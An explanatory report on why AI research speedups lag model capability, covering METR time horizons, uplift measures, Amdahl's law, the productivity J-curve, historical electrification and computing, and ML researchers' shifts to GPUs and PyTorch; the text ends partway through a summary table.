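# Adoption lags and workflow integration costs in realizing AI research speedups

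## What an adoption lag is and how research speedups are measured

An adoption lag is the time between when a technology can first help with some work and when an organization gets the full benefit. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), use those models in their own research to write code, run experiments and read the results. How quickly a lab turns a better model into faster research therefore affects how soon the next model arrives.

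In the spring of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that an Anthropic model could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, succeeding half the time, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at Anthropic at only about twice its earlier pace. Some of the difference is an adoption lag. Some comes from comparing two different quantities, task length and the pace of progress, and some from parts of research that stay slow however well people use the models.

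### From a capable model to faster progress

A new model speeds up research in several steps. The model has to exist, and staff have to get access to it, use it, and then change how they work. Research output then has to rise, and the lab has to use what it has learned to train a better model. A different obstacle can delay each step.

Staff may not get access to a model until a security review is finished, permissions are set for agents (AI models that carry out tasks with many steps on their own), or there is enough spare computing power to run the model for everyone. Labs shorten this delay through internal deployment, letting their own staff use a model before the public can. People who have access still take time to start using the model, because they have deadlines and a method that already works. Changing how the work is done tends to take longer still, because it involves several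 people at once: those who write the code, those who review it and those who decide what to try next.

Anthropic's account of its own automation includes data on these intermediate steps. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's codebase stayed constant from 2021 through 2024, although staff were copying snippets from chatbots from 2023. It began to rise in 2025, once Claude, Anthropic's model, could run code itself. This looks like a lag of a year or more, but it could equally mean that early chatbots were little help to good engineers.

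More code does not necessarily lead to more findings. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and note that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering. A team that writes its experiments in an hour may still wait days for the chips to run them. The last step, training the new model, also occupies a great deal of hardware for a long time, and practice with AI tools does not change that.

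### Measuring what a model can do

The simplest measure of capability is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report and checks whether its fix passes the project's own tests. Anthropic reports that SWE-bench scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once scores are that high, the benchmark can measure little further improvement. The percentage also doesn't show how much human work the tasks represent.

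METR devised the time horizon to get around both problems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI agent attempt the same tasks repeatedly and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

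where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task may take much less time for the engineer who wrote the code.

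According to Anthropic, the horizon of its best model grew from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's trend in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, and an organization that always needs six months to absorb a new model is in effect working with a horizon about a third as long as the best available.

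The slope of METR's time horizon trend seems more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

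A larger reservation is that the trend describes work with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare horizons on real internal work with those that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The inferred horizons were extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, so the conversion may account for part of the ratio. Much of a gap this large could still reflect the difference between tidy tests and messy real work. That difference is not adoption lag, because an organization cannot adopt a capability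 that the model does not yet have.

### Uplift and speedup

Capability measures describe a model, and three other measures describe the people and the company using it. These measures use different units, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

| Measure | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right | Percent |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Hours |
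| Coding uplift | How many times faster people write code with AI than without it | Multiple of coding speed |
| Researcher uplift | Factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, coding and non-coding work together | Multiple of output per person |
| R&D speedup | How many times faster a lab's AI progress is than it would be without AI help, counting compute (computing power) and other inputs | Multiple of the pace of progress |

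Anthropic has published several multiples that are easy to confuse. In April 2026 a Claude model made a piece of training code run about 52 times faster, a result that depends on that code and on the model's skill at one well-defined task. In the second quarter the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. This is a rough measure of coding uplift, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without it, which is a measure of researcher uplift. All three figures are consistent with a much smaller R&D speedup.

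The poll figure deserves extra caution because people are poor judges of their own uplift. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results provided little information about overall risk. It cited the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and its own past work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. The baselines also differ, since METR's twofold figure compares Anthropic with its own past, whereas an R&D speedup compares a lab with a hypothetical version of itself without AI help. The two agree only if AI caused the whole change and contributed almost nothing before it.

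Even with perfect data, researcher uplift should be far higher than R&D speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a lab whose progress has doubled in speed. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. Doubling the total means four units, so if compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three and therefore improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

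Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and can partly substitute for each other, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and experiment compute. With compute held fixed, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times the labor. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the equal weighting. Even so, the speedup is very likely to be smaller than the increase in labor, so a lab could have a tenfold researcher uplift and only a twofold R&D speedup at the same time, even with no adoption lag.

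### Amdahl's law

The step from coding uplift to researcher uplift involves a similar discount. The standard tool for it is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show how much a program gains from extra processors. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 10 times faster, the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The remaining work then takes up about 91% of the researcher's time. Making coding instantaneous would only raise S to 2.

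Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to Anthropic's code figures. If each piece of useful code requires a fixed amount of thinking, meeting and checking, and those activities used to fill half the week, then people could spend the whole week on them if coding took no time. They would finish twice as many projects and need twice as much code, so this process alone can't explain an eightfold rise. Either much of the extra code is worth less than the old code, or the non-coding work has sped up too, or people have moved toward projects that need more code. Anthropic reports some of this last change, with staff now building exploratory tools and fixing old problems that nobody would otherwise have worked on.

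Amdahl's law allows no substitution between tasks. Cotra's square-root rule, applied to the same example, would turn a tenfold gain in coding into an overall gain of about 3.2-fold, and it sets no upper limit on the overall gain. Which model is more accurate depends on whether faster coding can replace some of the slow work, for instance by letting a researcher simulate an experiment before using scarce compute to run it. Much of the disagreement about how far AI can accelerate research is over this question.

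### Lags and bottlenecks

An adoption lag closes as people learn the tool, managers grant permissions, and teams rebuild their routines. A bottleneck is a part of the work that limits the whole, and getting used to the tool is not enough to remove it. Both hold output below what a model's test scores suggest, so they can look identical at any given time.

An adoption lag and a bottleneck would affect output differently if models stopped improving today. With a lag, output per researcher would keep rising for months or years and then level off. It might dip first while people reorganize, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. With a bottleneck, output would stay where it is until more of whatever is scarce became available, and training courses and better tools would not raise it.

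Anthropic thinks it unlikely that AI models will stop improving, but it expects major changes even if they do, because most of the economy has barely begun to use today's models. This implies a long adoption lag, mostly in other organizations. Anthropic's own example also includes a bottleneck. In the first weeks of a security project called Glasswing, a Claude model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching flaws replaced finding them as the constraint.

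In AI research, the most obvious potential bottleneck is compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's acceleration already rules out the strongest claims that compute limits speedups, since extra labor has produced roughly a doubling without compute preventing it. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders cannot check it.

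Human review of AI-written code is harder to classify. Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. Some of that slowness is surely a lag, because reviewers can learn what to skip and labs can build automated checkers. It is unclear how much would remain after a year of practice.

The distinction is hard to observe because models keep improving. While a team spends six months learning to work with agents, the time horizon will roughly triple. If the team's output rises, the cause could be practice, the newer model's general improvement, or its removal of a specific bottleneck that the old model left in place. Separating these causes would require keeping the same people on the same model for many months, which a lab racing to build the next model has strong reasons to avoid.

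## The productivity J-curve and the hidden investment behind new technologies

Economists ran into a similar measurement problem with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth had slowed even though companies had been buying computers for about two decades. One possible explanation is that companies were also spending heavily on things statisticians don't count, such as retraining staff and redesigning work, and that the benefits came later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned this explanation into a formal model and estimated the size of the effect.

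The J-curve model describes general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which are used across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. A company that buys one usually has to make other investments before the purchase is worth much. Economists call this spending on training, software, data and reorganization intangible investment. It increases future output, but accountants rarely record it as capital.

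### How the model works

When a company moves its sales online, some staff stop making goods to build the ordering system and teach customers to use it. Their wages appear in the accounts as a cost, but the system and the know-how don't appear as assets, so the company seems to produce less from the same inputs. Later the system brings in orders, and the company seems to produce more from the same recorded inputs. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early years and too high in the later ones. Plotted over time, this error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

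Economists normally measure productivity growth by subtraction. They take the growth of output, remove the part that more capital and more labor can explain, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

g_Y = s_K·g_K + s_N·g_N + g_A

Each g is a growth rate: of output Y, capital K, labor N and productivity A. The weights s_K and s_N are the shares of income that go to capital and labor. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add a term for investment:

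g_Y = s_K·g_K + s_N·g_N + (1 − λ/z)·(zI/Y)·g_I + g_A*

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment, and λ is its value once the company has installed it and people know how to use it. The ratio zI/Y is the share of measured output that goes into equipment, g_I is the growth rate of that investment, and g_A* is true productivity growth. Capital's share s_K is larger than in the standard equation because it now includes the returns on hidden assets. If each dollar of equipment needs two dollars of training and reorganization, λ/z is 3, and the new term is negative when investment is growing because the company is giving up more and more measurable output to build hidden assets.

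Subtracting one equation from the other gives the error in the standard figure:

g_A* − g_A = (λ/z − 1)·(zI/Y)·(g_I − g_K)

Suppose equipment purchases are 2% of output and grow by 20% a year while the capital stock grows by 5%. If λ/z is 3, the standard figure for productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points a year. When the boom fades and investment grows more slowly than the capital stock, the figure is too high. If both grow at the same rate, there is no error, even though the company still makes hidden investments every year.

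λ/z is hard to estimate because nobody records the hidden investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market values to infer it. Investors should be willing to pay for trained staff and working routines as well as machines, so the amount by which a company's market value exceeds its recorded assets suggests how much hidden capital it has. In their regressions, a dollar of ordinary assets is associated with about a dollar of market value, and a dollar of accumulated R&D with between about $1.90 and $3. The method depends on share prices being right, and it can't distinguish hidden capital from a bubble or monopoly profits.

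Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) adjust US total factor productivity (TFP) for intangibles tied to computer hardware and software. Their adjusted TFP was 11.3% higher than official measures at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. Both figures describe the level of productivity, so they include errors that had built up over decades. The increase in the gap implies that official statistics understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017.

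### A lab that builds its own tools

The same arithmetic works for a single organization. A hypothetical lab has 100 researchers who each produce one finding a month. For six months it puts 15% of staff time into tooling for agents: test environments, permission systems, written guides to the codebase and automatic checks on results. The finished tools make research time 30% more productive, and upkeep takes 3% of staff time.

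| Phase | Time on research | Time on tooling | Findings per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Building the tools | 85% | 15% | 85 |
| Afterwards | 97% | 3% | 126 |

Findings per researcher fall 15% during the build and then jump 48%, but both changes are misleading as measures of productivity. Researchers are as productive during the build as before, but part of their output is tools, which this measure doesn't count. Some of the extra findings afterwards come from those tools. The lab gives up 90 findings and recovers them within four months of finishing the build, provided that no new model makes the tools obsolete first.

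Measuring researcher uplift while the tools are being built would make the AI model look like a hindrance. Lines of code, the measure behind Anthropic's eightfold figure, could give the opposite impression, because the count would include the code for the tools and could rise in the same months that findings fell.

If the lab instead kept spending 15% of its time on tools indefinitely, because there was always a better model to adapt to, the dip would appear only once. After that, counted output would still understate what the staff produce, but its growth rate would be about right.

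### Electric motors in American factories

The best-known historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with computing in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Much of the engineering detail comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

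Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first, most replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Engineers then divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, which made the shafts unnecessary.

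Without shafts, owners could redesign the building. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how walls no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead, so a factory could be a light, single-story structure. Managers could place machines in the order materials moved through the plant. One department could change its layout without shutting down the others. These changes mattered more than the energy savings.

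Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing TFP had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. The surge therefore came some 40 years after the first motors. Steam took longer still, nearly 50 years, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*

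David attributed the delay mainly to old factories that still worked. *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes his argument that replacing serviceable plants built for water and steam power was unprofitable. Electricity prices also contributed, since they fell substantially only after about 1914.

David and Wright credit the 1920s surge to changes in the labor market as well as to electrification. Mass immigration from Europe ended, hourly wages relative to prices rose to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919 and then rose by half in ten years, a pattern resembling a J-curve. But something other than electrification must have caused the steepest part of the fall, which came in the 1880s, because electric motors supplied only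 about 0.3% of factory power in 1889.

### The lag with computers

Computers raised productivity sooner. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs, who used industry panel data to trace the effect of computing on productivity. Peng found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked at roughly 0.6 percentage points in year 12.

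Peng gives three causes for the delay. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s. Many uses, above all the internet, were worth little until enough people had joined. The third and largest obstacle was reorganization. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of intangible investment (a λ/z of at least 2.7 in the J-curve model). Companies didn't increase spending on reorganization until the mid-1990s, a decade after PCs had reached people's desks. The industries that eventually gained most were the ones that invested most in redesigning work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

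If the release of ChatGPT in 2022 corresponds to the launch of the personal computer in 1981, then on the same timetable the first clear gains from AI would come around 2030 and the peak around 2034. Peng also finds that AI hardware spending is growing faster than computer spending did at the same stage, while spending on reorganization is growing more slowly.

That last comparison is shaky because intangible spending is hard to observe. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible spending in 2026. In May, Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say* reported a Goldman estimate that spending on data centers and other infrastructure would reach about $700 billion in 2026. Together, these figures suggest about 40 cents of intangible spending per hardware dollar, far below $1.70. Yet the same Goldman note said intangible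 spending was equivalent to hardware spending, with most of it recorded as ordinary cost. Either companies are neglecting reorganization or the statistics are missing it, and the available figures aren't enough to tell which.

### AI in American manufacturing

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study what happens inside a company during the dip, which industry-wide data can't show. One of their datasets is a 2021 survey that asked managers of manufacturing plants which technologies they used and where they used AI, for example in quality control or sales forecasting. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Both predate ChatGPT, so AI here means systems such as machine vision and predictive maintenance. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues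 (2026) report that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI.

The size of the loss depends on the method:

- Among plants with similar size, equipment and management, one standard deviation more AI use went with 1.33% lower TFP.
- When the researchers compared firms with their own past, the loss was around 2%.
- An estimate that aims to isolate cause and effect gives a loss of about 44%. It relies on plants that adopted AI only because they didn't lack the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

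McElheran and colleagues do not treat the 44% figure as typical. It comes from plants that were much less likely than average to be highly digitized, so they were poorly prepared to use AI. The estimate also assumes that having AI expertise affects a plant's productivity only through its use of AI, an assumption no test can fully confirm. The two smaller figures are a better guide to the average plant, though they may understate the loss if well-run plants were more likely to adopt AI.

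Much of the loss seems to have been real rather than a gap in the accounts. Plants that used more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older plants did worst. They tended to drop useful management routines, such as having shop-floor employees review performance figures, which accounts for roughly half of their loss. The factory evidence suggests that a reorganization can also make the remaining work worse for a while, unlike in the imaginary lab, where researchers did their remaining research as well as before.

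The recovery is less certain than the loss. Among firms still operating in 2021, sales, employment and labor productivity had grown faster since 2017 at those that used AI by 2017 than at the others. But the comparison leaves out firms that had closed, which biases the result upward. The data also lack the exact year each firm adopted AI, so the study can't show when losses turned into gains or whether the gains made up for the losses.

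### Which causes of delay apply to a research lab

Electrification took some 40 years to pay off and computers took at least eight. Several of the causes are weak in a research lab.

Durable machinery is the weakest reason to expect slow adoption in AI labs. A factory owner had good reason to wait until a building wore out, but a lab's methods consist mostly of software and habits, and the same chips can run an old experiment script or a new agent. Network effects are also small, because a lab can give every researcher access on the same day. They still matter somewhat, since an agent that searches past experiments is more useful if every team records its experiments in the same way.

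Expensive components are harder to dismiss. A lab avoids another company's markup by using its own model, but the chips that run agents for its staff can't train the next model or run experiments at the same time.

Reorganization and skills remain, and in Peng's account reorganization was the largest obstacle for computers. There is some reason to expect it to be a smaller obstacle for a lab. Younger plants lost less than older ones in the manufacturing study, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are young. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) examined 460 million job records and found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. Hiring from other firms brought little benefit. This is only indirect evidence about labs, since the study measured gains at the companies that hired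 the workers, not at the ones that trained them.

An AI model can do part of the reorganizing that its own adoption requires, which electric motors could not do for factories. A model can write much of the necessary tooling, so each improvement in models may reduce the intangible investment needed. People still have to agree on who checks the results and who decides what to try next.

The historical cases therefore give good reason to expect a lab to go through a period of investment in which measured output understates progress, but no reason to expect that period to last eight years. Earlier changes of tools within machine learning are a better guide to its length, because the workers and the kind of work were much the same.

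### Evidence that could rule out a J-curve

The J-curve is a suspiciously convenient explanation because it can account both for productivity that rises, since the hidden investment has paid off, and for productivity that doesn't, since the payoff is still to come. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge rival accounts of slow productivity growth, including Robert Gordon's argument that people expect too much of new technology. Their own results don't entirely remove the concern, because the model's early underestimates and later overestimates of the productivity level should cancel out in the long run, yet the gap was still widening in 2017, 36 years after the launch of the personal computer. Steadily growing investment in software could explain this, as could high share prices unrelated to hidden capital.

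Some productivity shortfalls may be permanent. In the position paper *Adopting AI in Practice Does Not Guarantee the Productivity Boost*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) treat a company's organization as a multiplier between zero and one on what AI could contribute. The multiplier is low if, for instance, managers set AI targets that have little to do with the work of the people using it. Practice makes staff better at using AI but doesn't fix bad targets, so a company with this problem would appear to be at the bottom of a J-curve but would stay there.

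Data can count against a J-curve explanation, because the hidden investment has to be large enough to explain the missing output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that companies would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of intangible investment for every dollar of recorded AI investment to account for the whole shortfall in US output in 2017. They considered this plausible for 2017 but thought AI unlikely to explain much of the shortfall in earlier years, when AI investment was far smaller. Their revised analysis describes the effect of AI as small but growing. A lab can make the same check. If its records show that researchers spend 2% of their time on tooling, tooling can't explain a 15% drop in findings.

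The J-curve can also be tested by comparing early and late adopters of AI, since early adopters should be further along the curve. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, has set out such a test in advance for Canadian firms. The hypothesis is that productivity rises after adoption, possibly following an initial dip, and then levels off. So far Agyekum has run the method only on 20,000 simulated firms, to confirm that it works, so there is no evidence yet about real ones. If real firms show no gain several years after adoption, despite heavy spending on reorganization, the J-curve will be hard to defend for them.

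A lab could run a smaller version by writing down its forecast before it starts. The imaginary lab expects 126 findings a month once its tools are finished. If, a year later, tooling takes only 3% of staff time but the lab still produces about 97 findings a month, the hidden investment is over and has yielded nothing. Either the tools don't help or a bottleneck is limiting the work.

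## How quickly machine learning researchers adopted GPUs and PyTorch

Machine learning researchers have changed their tools on a large scale at least twice since 2007. They first moved neural network training from ordinary processors to GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that draw images by doing thousands of small calculations at once. Later they moved most of their code to PyTorch, a software library, or framework, that handles the mathematics of training a network and runs it on the hardware. These changes took between one and six years, depending largely on when one starts counting, whereas factories took decades to make good use of electric motors.

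### GPUs before AlexNet

Researchers could use GPUs for general calculation once the chipmaker NVIDIA released CUDA, a system for programming them. IT Brief New Zealand's *NVIDIA's fascinating role in artificial intelligence* (2019) dates CUDA to 2006, when NVIDIA announced it, but programmers could not download it until 2007. Two years later, in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained one type of neural network 12 to 72 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million adjustable parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. Comparable published networks had fewer than 4 million parameters.

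Getting that speed took specialist work. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two large matrices on a GPU, only 0.5% of the time went to calculation and the rest to moving data between the computer's main memory and the GPU's own. So they kept the whole network in the GPU's memory and copied training examples over in large batches. For a second learning method they had to design a new algorithm, and the speedup was only 5- to 15-fold.

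Most computer vision researchers had little reason to go to this trouble, because they didn't use neural networks. In ImageNet, the field's best-known contest, which began in 2010, entrants had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The first winners used older statistical methods, and *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) counts no deep learning entries in 2010 or 2011. A GPU-trained network came first in a 2011 test of reading German traffic signs, with an error rate of 0.56% compared with 1.16% for people, but that was a much narrower problem.

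Even people who knew what GPUs could do sometimes used CPUs instead. Andrew Ng, a co-author of the 2009 study, worked on a Google project that trained a very large network on 16,000 CPU cores in 2012, as Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes. Google already owned huge CPU clusters. Clusters and GPUs each brought their own engineering complications, according to *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, so the better choice was not obvious.

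### The switch after 2012

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet contest in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained it on two gaming GPUs in five to six days, according to NVIDIA (2015). In NVIDIA's *How GPUs Help Computers Understand What They're Seeing*, the computer scientist Rob Fergus calls AlexNet's win "a big surprise".

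Other entrants switched almost at once. Milakov, in *Deep Learning With GPUs*, puts the share of teams using GPUs at 15% in 2012, 83% in 2013 and 95% in 2014. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists 4 entrants using GPUs in 2012 and 110 in 2014. Milakov worked for NVIDIA, which sells GPUs, but the contest's organizers describe the same change. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they report that the vast majority of 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to. The 2012 figure of four is harder to explain, since only one deep learning model competed that year. Either the Toronto team's submissions account for several of the four, or other entrants used GPUs for older methods.

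Shared code helped adoption, as did the win. Krizhevsky published the code for AlexNet, according to Packt's *The relationship between Caffe and Caffe2*, so others could start from a working program. Fergus's student Matt Zeiler had cut the error rate to below 12% by 2013 but was protective of the code because of plans for a startup. NVIDIA also gave hardware to contest teams that needed it, so GPU adoption among those teams somewhat overstates adoption across the profession.

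Easier software came too late to explain why contestants switched to GPUs. In September 2014, NVIDIA's *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library* introduced ready-made GPU routines. Combined with Caffe, a framework from the University of California, Berkeley, these routines let people define a network in a text file without writing any GPU code. By then, at least 90% of the teams were using GPUs. The routines probably mattered more to researchers who had never entered the contest.

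The contest figures reflect a change of method as well as hardware. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. A GPU offered much less to a researcher using the older methods in 2009, so ignoring it was not necessarily slow adoption. Measuring the lag from CUDA's release therefore overstates it, while measuring from AlexNet understates it because anyone already training neural networks could have seen the benefit three years earlier.

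### From TensorFlow to PyTorch

The early frameworks came out of universities, Theano from Montreal and Caffe from Berkeley. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and Rickard (2022) recalls in *TensorFlow vs. PyTorch* that the industry rallied around it. All three require a researcher to define the whole calculation as a fixed graph before running data through it (Paszke, 2019), which makes debugging awkward. PyTorch, which Facebook launched in 2017, runs each step immediately, like ordinary Python code, so a researcher can pause a model at any line and inspect the numbers.

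Horace He, a Cornell student and former PyTorch team intern, measured the switch from TensorFlow to PyTorch in *The State of Machine Learning Frameworks in 2019*, published in The Gradient (2019). He searched papers from major conferences for mentions of either framework, excluding papers that mentioned both and papers with authors from Google or Facebook. The shares below come from those counts.

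| Conference | Field | PyTorch share, 2018 | PyTorch share, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Computer vision | 41% | 69% |
| NAACL | Language | 26% | 76% |
| ACL | Language | 43% | 76% |
| ICLR | General machine learning | 31% | 57% |
| ICML | General machine learning | 37% | 57% |
| All five | | 38% | 67% |

Other counts give similar dates. At NeurIPS, another large conference, TensorFlow was still ahead in December 2018, but a year later 166 papers used PyTorch and 74 used TensorFlow, according to Futurum Group's *With the Rise of PyTorch TensorFlow’s Deep Learning Dominance May Be Waning*. O'Reilly's *One simple graphic* counted every paper that mentioned either framework in the first half of 2019 and found about 1,800 for each.

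TensorFlow papers at the five conferences rose only from 278 to 285, while PyTorch papers rose from 167 to 588. Much of PyTorch's gain must therefore have come from newcomers, users of other tools, or people who had not named a framework before. Established users moved more slowly. In *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2020) followed 161 authors who had published more TensorFlow papers than PyTorch papers in 2018 and found that 55% had switched by 2020. A growing field can change its tools faster than its existing members do, because newcomers have no old code to give up.

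Horace He attributes PyTorch's success with researchers to its easy debugging and well-designed interface. TensorFlow, by contrast, had changed its interface several times. Speed seems to have mattered less, since neither framework was clearly faster. Once most researchers used PyTorch, its popularity gave others a reason to choose it, because there was more code to borrow and collaborators already knew it.

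All of these shares come from a minority of papers. Hogarth and Benaich found that only 20 to 35% of conference papers named a framework and that 15% of papers published their code. Among public implementations listed on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to programs, 47% used PyTorch and 18% used TensorFlow. PyTorch's share was thus still slightly under half in 2020 when measured against all frameworks rather than TensorFlow alone. The website closed in July 2025, according to Coursera, and its closure ended the longest public data series on framework use.

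### Why companies moved at different speeds

OpenAI made PyTorch its standard framework in January 2020 (OpenAI, 2020), three years after PyTorch's launch and about a year after it overtook TensorFlow at conferences. OpenAI's projects had previously used many frameworks, and many teams had switched to PyTorch before the announcement. The company said it wanted to increase research productivity, and reported that the switch had cut the time to try out an idea in generative modeling from weeks to days. That is a large gain from a change of software, but it covers one research area and is self-reported. When it announced the move, OpenAI was still writing code to connect its specialized GPU routines to PyTorch.

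Companies running products had more to lose than researchers by switching to PyTorch. Their models had to work on phones, or on servers where Python was too slow, and TensorFlow had solutions for both. A 10% gain in running speed means little to a researcher but can save a large company millions of dollars. PyTorch already led in research by 2019, but KDnuggets' *OpenAI is Adopting PyTorch… They Aren't Alone* (2020) reports a Stack Overflow survey from that year in which 10.3% of developers used TensorFlow and 3.3% used PyTorch or its predecessor Torch.

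The difference has narrowed but not disappeared. The PyTorch Foundation's review of 2024 cites a Linux Foundation report that put PyTorch's adoption rate for training models at 63%. *A Comparative Survey of PyTorch vs TensorFlow for Deep Learning* (2025) still rates TensorFlow as the more complete choice for production.

Google's researchers faced a different constraint, because their employer had built TensorFlow. The Gradient called them a captive audience and mentioned grumbling from those who wanted another framework. Many eventually left TensorFlow for JAX, which Google had released in 2018. JAX can calculate some derivatives much faster than the older frameworks, and it works well on Google's AI chips. DeepMind announced in December 2020 that it was using JAX to speed up its research, but outsiders can't tell when half of its staff had switched. Few researchers elsewhere followed. The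 Reddit user hcarlens, who had compiled a report on machine learning competitions, expected some contestants to be using JAX and was surprised to find none.

### How long each change took

| Change | Usable from | Half of those counted used it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, counting from CUDA | 2007 | 2013 | About 6 |
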